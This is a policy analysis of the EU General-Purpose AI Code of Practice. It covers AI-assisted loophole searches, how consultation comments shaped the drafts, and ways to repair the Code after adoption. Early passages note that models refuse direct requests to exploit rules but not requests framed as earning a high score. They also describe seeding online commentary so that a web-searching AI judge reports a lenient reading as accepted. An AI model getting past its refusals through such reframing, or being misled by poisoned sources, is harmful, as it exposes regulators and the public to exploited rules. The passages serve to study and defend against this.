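Confidentiality is a more immediate problem. Reviewers who send a draft and a list of suspected loopholes to an AI company's servers may show a firm covered by the code where the text is weak. They could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Liu and colleagues used an open-weight policy model in their main experiment, and four others found 46% to 52% of the known loopholes in the real rules. Using models from several developers would also make one company's bias easier to notice.

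Outsiders can influence a search without controlling the model. In *AI & Law Stuff*, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin (2026) describes how an interested party can publish its views on a question that few others have written about, so that the other side's AI retrieves them. His example is a French budget dispute in which much of the legal debate took place in specialist journals. Many of the Code's measures have little published commentary, so a signatory could post several articles defending a lenient reading. A judge model that searched the web might then report that the reading was widely accepted. Reviewers can prevent this by giving the judge a fixed set of sources.

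Signatories can run the same searches on the published Code, using models they have not released. They need only one loophole that works, while the drafters have to find and repair all the serious ones. But the drafters can search a draft before the companies see it, and the AI Office can close some loopholes by announcing how it interprets a measure. A company also needs lawyers to check what the model proposes, because relying on a false loophole could lead to a fine.

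Models may refuse a direct request to exploit the rules, but this offers little protection. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to earn a high score. Researchers have therefore limited what they publish. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 tax schemes and shared the full set with IRS researchers, and the German team published only flaws it thought would not cause serious harm if exploited.

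### Government use in 2026

No government or drafting body appears to have published an AI search of its own rules for loopholes. Estonia has come closest to adopting the idea. A member of the public built an AI tool that found that a mistake in legislation was letting online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI.

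Other governments use AI for less adversarial work. Italy's Chamber of Deputies backs a project that checks bills against drafting standards, and the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use a tool that scans regulations for ways to simplify them. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the goal was to cut regulation by a third. A tool with that goal could open loopholes, because a clause that closes one can look like unnecessary detail.

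Governments that use AI models also still need people to do much of the checking. Stokel-Walker reports that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Sorting comments is easier than judging a legal argument. Staff in the US Congress now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and lawyers there say that repairing an AI-written bill takes them longer than drafting one (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). If models also write the replacement wording for a code, the drafters could face the same extra work.

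## How comments changed the drafts of the EU code

The drafters relied mainly on written comments and meetings to find flaws in the Code before its adoption. The participants, about 1,000 in all, came from AI companies, rights holders' associations, campaign groups, universities and governments. The drafters have said that the comments led to substantial changes, but they explained few of them individually, and the AI Office kept the submissions confidential. To see what the comments changed, outsiders therefore have to compare the drafts with the comments that some participants published.

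### Four working groups and three drafts

The AI Office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how providers of models with systemic risk should assess the risks, reduce them by technical means, and govern them inside the company. Five chairs and eight vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, and was giving them legal advice.

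| Round | Comments due | Days to comment | Submissions | Days from deadline to next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | September 2024 | – | 427 | – |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 | 21 |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 | 55 |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | Unknown | 102 |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives these counts. No total for the last round appears to be public. Each organisation could send only one response per survey, however many of its staff took part, so the counts understate how many people contributed.

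The drafters would have had to read about 17 comments a day, while also rewriting the text, to cover every comment on the first draft before the second appeared. They admitted that time was short and warned participants not to read anything into passages that hadn't changed, because they might not have reached them. An unchanged passage in the second draft is therefore poor evidence that the drafters rejected a comment on it.

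The working groups also met to discuss the drafts. Participants could ask the chairs questions, answer polls and comment aloud if they got one of a limited number of speaking slots. Providers presented their views in separate workshops. The European Commission said in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that all participants would receive the minutes. Representatives of the member states met the chairs separately. In the last round the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other companies' models, as the Commission announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

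### What the survey asked

The survey form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), was 57 pages long. For each measure, participants chose one of four ratings: remove it, edit it substantially, edit it lightly, or leave it nearly unchanged. They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. The table compares the form with what a structured review would record.

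| Structured review | Survey on the first draft |
|---|---|
| The clause | Separate questions for each measure and sub-measure |
| The way it fails | A general request to explain the rating |
| The harm that follows | No general question |
| A proposed rewording | A box for suggestions |
| Severity, likelihood and ease of repair | A rating of how much editing the measure needed |
| A second rating after discussion | None |
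| A written reply from the drafters | None to individual comments |

The rating shows how much a participant wanted to change a measure, but not why. A company that found a measure expensive and an engineer who had spotted a dangerous loophole in it might both have asked for substantial editing, so the drafters would have had to read the explanations to tell the two apart.

The form covered gaps well, with repeated questions about which measures were missing. It raised backfiring in two places, with questions about when independent assessment of a model would be counterproductive and what kinds of public transparency would increase systemic risk. It had no question about how a company could comply with a measure and still defeat its purpose, although one of the drafters' principles in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was that detailed measures should be "robust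 to circumvention or misspecification".

Participants had the least space to comment on the most complicated measures. Answers about a transparency or copyright measure could run to 2,000 characters, but most answers about a systemic-risk measure were limited to 500, or roughly 80 words. The invented rewording of the incident deadline in the structured review example above is about 120 words long, so it would not have fitted. Participants could attach up to five pages, but the AI Office said it would disregard links to other material.

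For the third draft, the form on the text as a whole asked for a satisfaction rating and allowed longer answers, up to 5,000 characters. ACT | The App Association's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a copy completed by a trade group for software developers, dated 27 March 2025. ACT objected that small companies unable to meet an obligation would have to email the AI Office, which it called "neither realistic nor scalable". A drafter could act on that objection because ACT identified the mechanism and who would struggle with it. ACT also warned that the exemptions for small companies and open-source models were too loosely defined, which could lead to inconsistent application and legal uncertainty and deter smaller companies from taking part. It gave no example of a company or model whose status was unclear, though a form that required a scenario would have prompted one.

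### Changes that the drafters explained

The best evidence that comments changed the text comes from short notes in the second draft, headed "Explanation of changes". One concerns the safety report that a company sends to the AI Office, which the first draft would have required to match what the company used internally when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Some participants replied that this was onerous and would distort the internal decisions. The drafters gave the example of a legal department that might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. They dropped the requirement and asked companies to report the reasoning behind their decisions instead.

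The first draft contained a counterproductive measure. Commenters found it, and the drafters acknowledged the problem and said they had fixed it. They did not identify the commenters in their notes or say how many there were. Other notes are less specific. For example, the drafters wrote that they added a list of safeguards to consider because some participants wanted more detail about which safeguards a company must adopt.

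For most changes the link has to come from dates and wording. The table follows three provisions through all four versions.

| Version | Performance indicators | Discrimination as a systemic risk | Opt-outs other than robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Promised but mostly missing, which was "not a final decision" | Mandatory: "Large-scale illegal discrimination" | "best efforts in accordance with widely used industry standards" |
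| Second draft | More than 40, described as "preliminary" | Mandatory: "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | "best efforts that are proportionate to their size and capacities" |
| Third draft | None | Not mandatory | "make best efforts to identify and comply" |
| Final Code | None | Not mandatory | "identify and comply" |

### Performance indicators

The drafters invited participants to propose indicators for every measure in the first draft. They attached more than 40 indicators to the second draft and asked for comments on them. Some had numerical targets. One called for half of a company's licensees to report "actionable evidence" about the most serious risks. A company would have little control over that figure, and if its model were safe, its licensees might have nothing to report.

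By the third draft, the drafters had removed all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final text. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, but did not explain the decision. Miles Brundage and Microsoft had published or circulated objections to the second draft. Brundage thought several targets would distort companies' behaviour, and Microsoft feared that fixed metrics would lock in current methods. The timing and content of these objections fit the change, so comments probably contributed to it.

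The link is still an inference, because the drafters already shared some of these doubts. In the second draft, they argued against requiring a fixed set of safeguards, which might become outdated or "actively counterproductive", and wrote that an "outcome-based approach is likely most effective". The German economics ministry received Microsoft's paper asking for "outcome-oriented" measures seven weeks later, on 10 February 2025, so the paper's similarity to the third draft is not enough to show that the drafters adopted the company's position.

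That paper also shows why the survey is an incomplete record of the comments. Microsoft's subsidiary sent it to the German ministry 26 days after the survey on the second draft closed. Germany has a seat on the AI Board, whose members met the chairs, so a company could reach the drafters through a national government. There is no public evidence that the ministry passed this paper on.

A few indicators survived in another form. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), the two experts who led the work on the copyright section, wrote in their introduction to it in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had moved the features of some indicators into the measures. One indicator in the second draft was "A single document approved by the Signatory" setting out its copyright policy, and the final text still requires a single document. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that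 other indicators disappeared. One would have required a company's copyright policy to list every opt-out method the company honoured besides robots.txt, which would have made its choices easier to check.

### Fundamental rights among the systemic risks

The first draft made large-scale illegal discrimination a mandatory risk and let signatories consider large-scale invasions of privacy. The second draft kept discrimination mandatory but excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. It also added a separate list of risks that signatories had to consider but did not have to treat as systemic, including surveillance, sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. The survey had asked how the Code should deal with such images, so comments may have influenced where the drafters put them, but the drafters' note on the changes does not mention any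 such comments.

The third draft then removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Within a week, on 18 March, the digital-rights organisation CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. CAIDP, a policy group in three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the new requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

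These comments did not restore discrimination to the list. Under the final Code, a signatory still decides for itself whether a risk to fundamental rights is systemic. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) still includes a high level of protection for "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter" in its general objective, so the drafters kept rights in the Code's purpose but made them less prominent in its duties.

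The chairs explained in their closing statement that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. That does not explain why the text changed between December and March, because the second draft already had "specific to high-impact capabilities" as its first criterion and still kept discrimination on the list of risks. The drafters must have come to apply the same criterion differently.

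Comments may have prompted the change. Ball and Brundage urged the drafters to shorten the list after the first draft, and others may have done so in confidential replies to the second. The AI Office's lawyers may also have prompted it. The Office added a box to the second draft saying that the meaning of systemic risk had to be the same for all providers, including non-signatories, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. We can't tell from the evidence which of these was the cause, and the drafters may also have changed their minds without prompting.

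### Opt-outs from AI training

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has reserved that right, or "opted out". The Act requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Website owners can opt out through robots.txt, but this works badly for a song or photograph that appears on many sites its rights holder does not control. Rights holders therefore wanted companies to honour other signals as well, such as metadata embedded in the song or image file.

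In all three drafts, signatories promised to obey robots.txt but only to make "best efforts" with other machine-readable opt-out signals. COMMUNIA, an association that defends users' rights and the public domain, had commented since the first survey (COMMUNIA, 2024). In its post *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (4 April 2025), it argued that signatories should commit fully to every standardised signal. According to COMMUNIA, the chairs replied that the Code could require compliance only with signals based on an international standard, and that robots.txt was the only one. COMMUNIA found no basis for that limit in EU law, which requires only that the opt-out be machine-readable.

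Rights holders made the same objection more forcefully. STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, from a coalition of authors, performers and other rights holders, said that the drafters had "largely ignored or dismissed" their comments and that robots.txt was still the only opt-out method providers had to respect. IMPALA (2025), which represents independent music companies, published the statement on 28 March. Slaughter and May pointed out that the duty to respect an opt-out is absolute, so a company could make its best efforts, satisfy the Code and still infringe copyright.

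Others thought the drafters were already asking too much. Three days before the rights holders' statement, the economic think tank Bruegel (2025) called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

The final text no longer contains the words "best efforts". Signatories commit to identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols that an international or European standards body has adopted. They make the same commitment for state-of-the-art protocols that rights holders widely use and that the parties have generally agreed on in talks at EU level. COMMUNIA wrote in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the experts "finally answered our calls".

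This is the strongest of the three links between comment and change. The comments are public and dated, they identify the words at fault, and the drafters removed those words after keeping them for three drafts. But the drafters did not publish their reason, so the evidence that comments caused the change comes from a participant who wanted the change.

In the third draft, a protocol could qualify for the commitment through a cross-industry process, whereas the final text requires adoption by a formal standards body or general agreement at EU level. The final commitment is firmer but may cover fewer protocols. AI providers take part in the EU-level talks, so a provider that dislikes a new protocol can help keep it outside the commitment by withholding agreement.

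#### When criticism removes a measure

The same chapter shows that critics can lose a measure by attacking it as too weak. The second draft would have required signatories to make reasonable efforts to check whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law. The third draft reduced this to asking whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt. The rights holders' coalition said that this would eliminate any meaningful duty to check. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), published on 21 March, criticised the chapter for dealing mostly with data that companies crawl from the web.

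According to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary meeting that the drafters might drop the measure because every category of participant had criticised it. They dropped it. The link to comments is better documented here than for the opt-outs, because a participant reports the chair's own explanation. But the result was the opposite of what the rights holders wanted, and it widened the gap that COMMUNIA had identified. The final text only notes that copyright law still applies to material that others have crawled. If the comment form had recorded the purpose of each objection, the drafters could have separated people who wanted a stronger check from people who wanted none.

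Participants' accounts also need checking against the text. COMMUNIA wrote that the final chapter had dropped all commitments to disclose information publicly. That is right for the summary of a company's copyright policy, which signatories were to publish under the second draft and are now only "encouraged" to publish. It looks wrong for web crawlers. The third draft gave publication as one example of how a company might inform rights holders about its crawlers. The final version drops the words "for example" and commits signatories to inform rights holders "by making public such information". The drafters seem to have strengthened this duty in the last round, and COMMUNIA, one of its main advocates, seems to have missed the change.

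### Who had influence

Industry representatives complained that AI providers, who would have to carry out the Code's commitments, made up only about 4% of the participants. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, by contrast, argued in Tech Policy Press on 30 June 2025 that US firms were weakening the Code. They wrote ten days before the Code was published, so they were criticising the drafting process, not the published text.

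The 4% figure is a poor measure of influence, because participants did not vote and providers had their own workshops, where a smaller group gives each person more time. If the 1,000 participants were divided evenly among the working groups, a two-hour meeting would give each of the 250 people in a group 29 seconds to speak. If 40 provider representatives (4% of 1,000) met the chairs for two hours, each would have three minutes. Industry's share was also larger than 4%, since trade associations and companies that build on others' models took part under separate categories.

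Only providers could refuse to sign the Code. Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. COMMUNIA concluded in April that the drafters could go only as far as providers were willing to follow. Rights holders also applied pressure by declaring that no Code would be better than the third draft, but they could only hope to persuade the AI Office and the AI Board to find the text inadequate.

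The providers' power also had limits. If the Code was unfinished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules by itself. A provider that helped to block the Code therefore risked binding rules that it had less chance to shape. Even so, the Code was finished almost ten weeks after the Act's target date of 2 May 2025, a delay that COMMUNIA attributes to several participants who pushed back against the text.

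Judging only by the changes, providers gained more than they lost. The drafters removed the performance indicators, took discrimination off the mandatory list, dropped the check on third-party datasets and made some copyright disclosures voluntary. But they strengthened the opt-out measure despite providers' likely objections and kept external evaluation, though with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign the final code.

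Not all of these changes are evidence of industry pressure. Brundage, an independent critic, also disliked several of the indicators. COMMUNIA reports that AI providers and civil society groups both objected to an early proposal for limiting copies of protected works in the output of downstream products, because it would have led companies to install filters that could block lawful uses. The drafters removed it in the second draft. Because both groups objected, the deletion doesn't show which of them influenced the drafters.

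Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that industry participation significantly shaped the Code. They attribute this partly to the Act's history. Legislators added general-purpose AI late in their negotiations and left the rules for it vague, and formal standards would have taken too long, so much of the detail was left to a code that gives providers considerable discretion. That explanation is persuasive, but their paper does not independently support the charge about US firms, because it cites the Tech Policy Press article and Oueslati is an author of both.

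The submissions and the minutes of the provider workshops would provide stronger evidence. A researcher could check whether providers asked for a change before it appeared, whether anyone else did, and how many of the providers' requests the drafters refused. The number of refusals matters most, because public arguments about lobbying focus on requests that succeeded.

### A summary of comments in California

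*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) shows that reviewers can explain how they used comments without identifying the commenters. A group of experts advising California on AI policy posted a draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form. The final version, published in June, includes a section on the feedback and the changes that followed.

The group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society organisations sent the vast majority, with each sector accounting for at least a quarter. The group summarised the requests for clarification, substantive criticisms and suggestions for further research, then explained how it had used them in the final report. It did not attribute comments to individuals because the form had promised privacy.

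California's experts had an easier task than the EU drafters. They had one round of comments on an advisory report that no company had to sign, and they received less than a fifth as many submissions as the EU drafters did on either of their first two drafts. Outsiders also cannot tell from the experts' summary whether a particular company got what it asked for. But despite the promise of confidentiality, the experts showed which sectors had commented, what the main criticisms were and what the group did about them.

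The AI Office could have published a similar but more precise account from information it already held. Every reply to its first survey recorded the participant's category, such as provider, rights holder or civil society group, and a rating for each measure the participant chose to assess. The Office could have shown, without identifying anyone, how many participants in each category wanted each measure removed, edited or kept. The charge of industry influence would be much stronger if, for example, most providers and few others had asked to remove discrimination from the mandatory list, and weaker if the requests had come equally from every category.

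## Repairing a code after adoption

Until the Commission published the Code in July 2025, reviewers' simplest remedy for a flaw was to ask the drafters to change the sentence. They can still ask for a different interpretation of the sentence, an amendment to the Code, or a change to related standards and laws. The quicker remedies need fewer people to agree, but they can fix less.

| Remedy | Who decides | How long it takes | What it can fix |
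|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a clause by its purpose | The signatory, then the AI Office, and the EU courts in a dispute | No time at first, but years if it goes to court | Loopholes |
| Official guidance | The Commission, including its AI Office | Months | Loopholes, some gaps and some measures that backfire |
| An agreed reading among signatories | The signatories, with the AI Office in the chair | Months | Measures that backfire, and loopholes that most signatories want closed |
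| Amending the Code | The drafters, the Commission and then each signatory | Nine months for the original, perhaps less for an update | All three flaws, within the limits of Articles 53 and 55 |
| A harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Years | All three flaws, within the same limits |
| Changing the Act | The Commission for the computing threshold, and Parliament and the member states for the rest | Several months to several years | All three flaws, including gaps in the Act itself |

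### Reading a clause by its purpose

Under Recital 9, signatories are to read the Safety and Security chapter in light of its aim, so the AI Office can apply this remedy as soon as someone spots a flaw. In the earlier example, a company skips external evaluation for ten releases in a row because each model is "similarly safe" to the one before. The wording allows this, but the exception is meant to avoid repeating assessments that still apply, and after ten releases the last outside assessment no longer applies.

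EU lawyers have established methods for such readings. In its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the European Commission considered wording, context and purpose, along with two general principles of EU law. *Effet utile* favours the reading that gives a provision practical effect, and proportionality rules out demanding more than the aim requires. For the ten releases, *effet utile* supports a new external evaluation, while a company could cite proportionality to argue against evaluating every minor update.

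#### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax law relies heavily on this remedy. A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority disregard an arrangement that fits the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to value-added tax (VAT) in 2006, in a case about the British bank Halifax.

Halifax, a bank, wanted to build call centres. A business can reclaim the VAT on its costs only in proportion to the sales on which it charges VAT. Most banking services are exempt, so Halifax could have reclaimed less than 5% of the VAT on the work. It arranged for companies in its own group to commission the work and trade with one another so that the group could reclaim all the VAT.

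The Court held that such an arrangement is abusive if the tax advantage is contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective evidence shows that gaining it was the essential aim. The authority may then charge tax as if the artificial steps had not happened. A 2016 directive requires every member state to have a similar general rule for company tax.

These rules make the law less predictable for honest taxpayers. Suppose two companies each borrow €50 million from a foreign subsidiary and save €1 million a year in tax. One borrows only for the tax saving. The other needs the money to build a factory, and its subsidiary has spare cash. Because the contracts are identical, the second company cannot be sure that the tax authority will accept its loan. It may pay for advice, or borrow from a bank at a higher interest rate. Britain reduces this uncertainty by applying its general anti-abuse rule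 only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably call reasonable, and by requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel before using the rule.

The Court's test would probably not cover the ten releases, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to publish small updates. Recital 9 has no condition about motive, so it applies to more conduct than the tax rule does and gives an honest company less warning.

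A fine would be harder to defend than a correction. In Halifax, the Court held that abuse could lead to repayment but not to a penalty, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis. A signatory fined for following the Code's literal wording would probably make the same argument. The AI Office would have a stronger legal position if it announced its reading and applied it to later releases.

### Guidance and agreed readings

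The Commission can issue guidance without any signatory's consent, and Recital 9 commits signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with it. Guidance can also be fairly quick to produce. The Commission consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose models in April and May 2025 and published them on 18 July. It could reverse them just as quickly, and because the distillation loophole comes from its own rule for counting compute, it could close that loophole without amending the Code or the Act.

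Guidance cannot create new duties, but it can partly fill a gap in the list of risks. When signatories list possible systemic risks, Measure 2.1 requires them to take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. The Office could notify signatories that it considers large-scale discrimination a systemic risk. Each company would still decide whether the risk met the Act's definition, but leaving it out would be much harder to justify.

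The Commission may already be moving this way. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four mandatory risks. A press announcement has much less weight than guidance, and this one did not change the Code's list.

An official can also use guidance to stretch a rule instead of repairing it, as in Chilson's scenario of a hostile agency under SB 1047.

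Signatories can also use their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to agree on how to interpret the code. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 at which the Office explained how analysing the way people use a released model can support monitoring and risk assessment. The members also discussed copyright.

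The Taskforce is well placed to find measures that backfire, because its members have to carry them out. It is less reliable at finding loopholes. If one company exploits a loophole alone, its rivals have a reason to close it, but if all of them benefit, only the Office has a reason to close it. A lenient reading that members agree on could even gain legal weight, because the Code's glossary defines best practice partly by what providers accept.

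### Amending the Code

Article 56(6) of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus reworded, requires the Commission and the AI Board to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants achieve the code's objectives and whether the code helps to apply the Act properly. The Commission must also publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate review and adaptation of the code "as appropriate".

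The monitoring duty has two weak points. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but the paragraph does not require it to publish what the monitoring found. The Act also expected codes to contain performance indicators where appropriate, but the drafters removed them all, so the Commission has no agreed measure of success. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommended that the AI Office and the Code's architects report publicly on the successes and shortcomings of the Code's design, including which drafting meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying.

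In its FAQ, the European Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The Office may also propose formal updates in response to changes in technology or risk, or to experience with the rules. In a longer Q&A, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission still referred to this review in the future tense.

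The drafters had wanted a more definite mechanism. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to present a mechanism for updating the Code along with the final text. They suggested a review about every two years, lighter than the original nine-month drafting process, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

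#### Signatories must sign again

An emergency update of that kind does not fit the Commission's procedure. The Office will share a new text with signatories and invite them to sign it, and a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. An update could take effect immediately only if companies had agreed to that in advance.

The need for new signatures also weakens ordinary updates. If an update required companies to compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested, the company that had gained most from the old wording would have the strongest reason not to sign. The FAQ does not explain what effect that company's signature on the 2025 version would have if it refused.

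The Commission still has some leverage. If it found the old version no longer adequate, the company would have to show compliance by other means. The FAQ suggests that non-signatories do this with a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, so the company would still have to explain how it dealt with the new requirement. The Commission could also use its power to impose common rules, which would apply whether or not a company had signed the Code.

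#### What reviewers want revisited

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* lists changes that the organisation, a non-profit with AI companies among its members, hoped to see in later versions. It had taken part in all four working groups and approved of most of the final text. Its requests call for different remedies:

- It called the computing threshold an imprecise proxy for risk and wanted the Code to reflect better methods, aligned as far as possible with thresholds elsewhere. But the figure of 10^25 is in the Act, so amending the Code cannot change it.
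- It asked for more detail on external evaluation before and after release. Guidance can supply this, and the AI Office began work on evaluators' qualifications in 2026.
- It wanted a "robust" safe harbour for evaluators. Measure 3.5 already forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential user data. Extending that promise to researchers whom the company did not select would take new wording.
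- It wanted clearer rules on what companies publish about their models, safety frameworks and reports, and when. Firm rules would also take new wording, though guidance could encourage companies in the meantime.

### Standards and changes to the Act

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code, because the Act lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard appears. But European standards bodies are slow. The Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and when the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it cited the delay in preparing those standards as one reason.

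A standard would also make any remaining loophole more serious, because following a standard creates a presumption of compliance and following the Code does not. The AI Office can therefore more easily challenge a company that meets only the wording of the Code than one that meets only the wording of a standard. A standard may well repair flaws in the Code, but reviewers should examine a draft standard at least as closely as a draft code.

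The Commission can change the computing threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Under the amended Article 97, Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission could therefore meet the request for a better threshold within a year, but in July 2026 the figure was still 10^25. Raising it would spare companies that the drafters never had in mind, but it would also leave more small, capable models to be designated individually, which is slower.

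Other changes to the Act need ordinary legislation, including any that add duties Articles 53 and 55 leave out, such as reporting near misses. Legislation can pass quickly when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and its final position on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

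### What enforcement can reveal

Choosing a sensible remedy for a loophole requires knowing whether companies use it, and the AI Office has been able to demand that information since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that its first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 of the Act requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and wrong or misleading answers can lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq.

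The Office could settle some of the doubts in earlier sections by asking each signatory, for example, which reference model it used for its latest release and when outsiders last tested a model in that series. If no company has skipped several evaluations in a row, a sentence of guidance will be enough, but if several companies have, the case for new wording is much stronger.

The Office has few people to ask such questions and check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only in a recital, which explains a law and does not impose a duty.

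### Repeating the review as models change

American controls on AI chips show how long it can take to repair a rule after companies adapt to it. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia was offering a version with slower connections. The government restricted that version a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits. The government did not require a licence to export that chip to China until April 2025.

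With a review every two years, known flaws would stay open for similar periods. The Code requires companies to review their safety frameworks more often than the Commission has promised to review the Code. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework inadequate, for example after a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities. The AI Office could adopt the same rule for the Code, with a short review each year and an earlier one when something important changes.

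To keep such reviews short, the coordinator can record the fact each measure depends on. Reviewers then reread a measure when that fact changes instead of on a fixed schedule. The table gives some examples.

| Part of the rules | What it assumes | When to review it again |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for companies that find no qualified evaluator | Qualified evaluators are scarce | The AI Office has identified enough of them |
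| Security exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one | A thief gains little from the weaker model | Someone releases a much stronger downloadable model, which exempts many others at once |
| Use of models from before July 2025 as reference models | Their risks were acceptable | A new test or an incident suggests otherwise |
| Safety chapter as a whole | Only 5 to 15 companies must follow it | A sixteenth company comes under the duties |

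Someone has to watch for these changes. In their closing statement, the chairs warned the Commission that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a separate foresight unit of technical experts. The Office has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which could do part of this work.

### Reporting a loophole without advertising it

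A reviewer who publishes a loophole informs the regulator and the companies at the same time. The existing private channels are for alleged breaches. Verdict reports that the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools keep submissions confidential, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) mentions another channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and suspect a provider of breaking the rules. A loophole that nobody has used is not a breach, so the Office should also open a private address for reporting flaws in the code's text.

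A reviewer who finds a flaw in the Code could tell the AI Office first and publish about six weeks later. This would match the timing in Measure 3.5 for outside evaluators who find a weakness in an AI model. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

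Six weeks may be enough for the Office to announce how it reads a clause, but not to amend the Code. If the flaw needs new wording, the reviewer could publish the measure's number and the harm that might follow, but hold back the worked example. The reviewer may have to hold back the proposed rewording too, since a careful reader can often work out the loophole from it.

Keeping a finding secret prevents other experts from checking it and the public from pressing for a repair. Secrecy also achieves less for laws than for software. Few companies could exploit a loophole in the safety chapter, and their lawyers have had the text since July 2025, so they may well have found it already. The argument for secrecy is stronger when the person likely to exploit the flaw is an outsider, such as a thief who learns that incident reports contain working methods of attack.

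Regulators can also require those who use loopholes to disclose them. Since 2004, Britain has made advisers who design certain kinds of tax arrangement report them to the authorities, and the EU has done the same under a 2018 directive. The AI Office could similarly use its requests for information to ask signatories to list every exception they relied on and how they interpreted it. The Act requires the Office to keep such answers confidential, so it could learn of a loophole and prepare to close it before other companies used it too.
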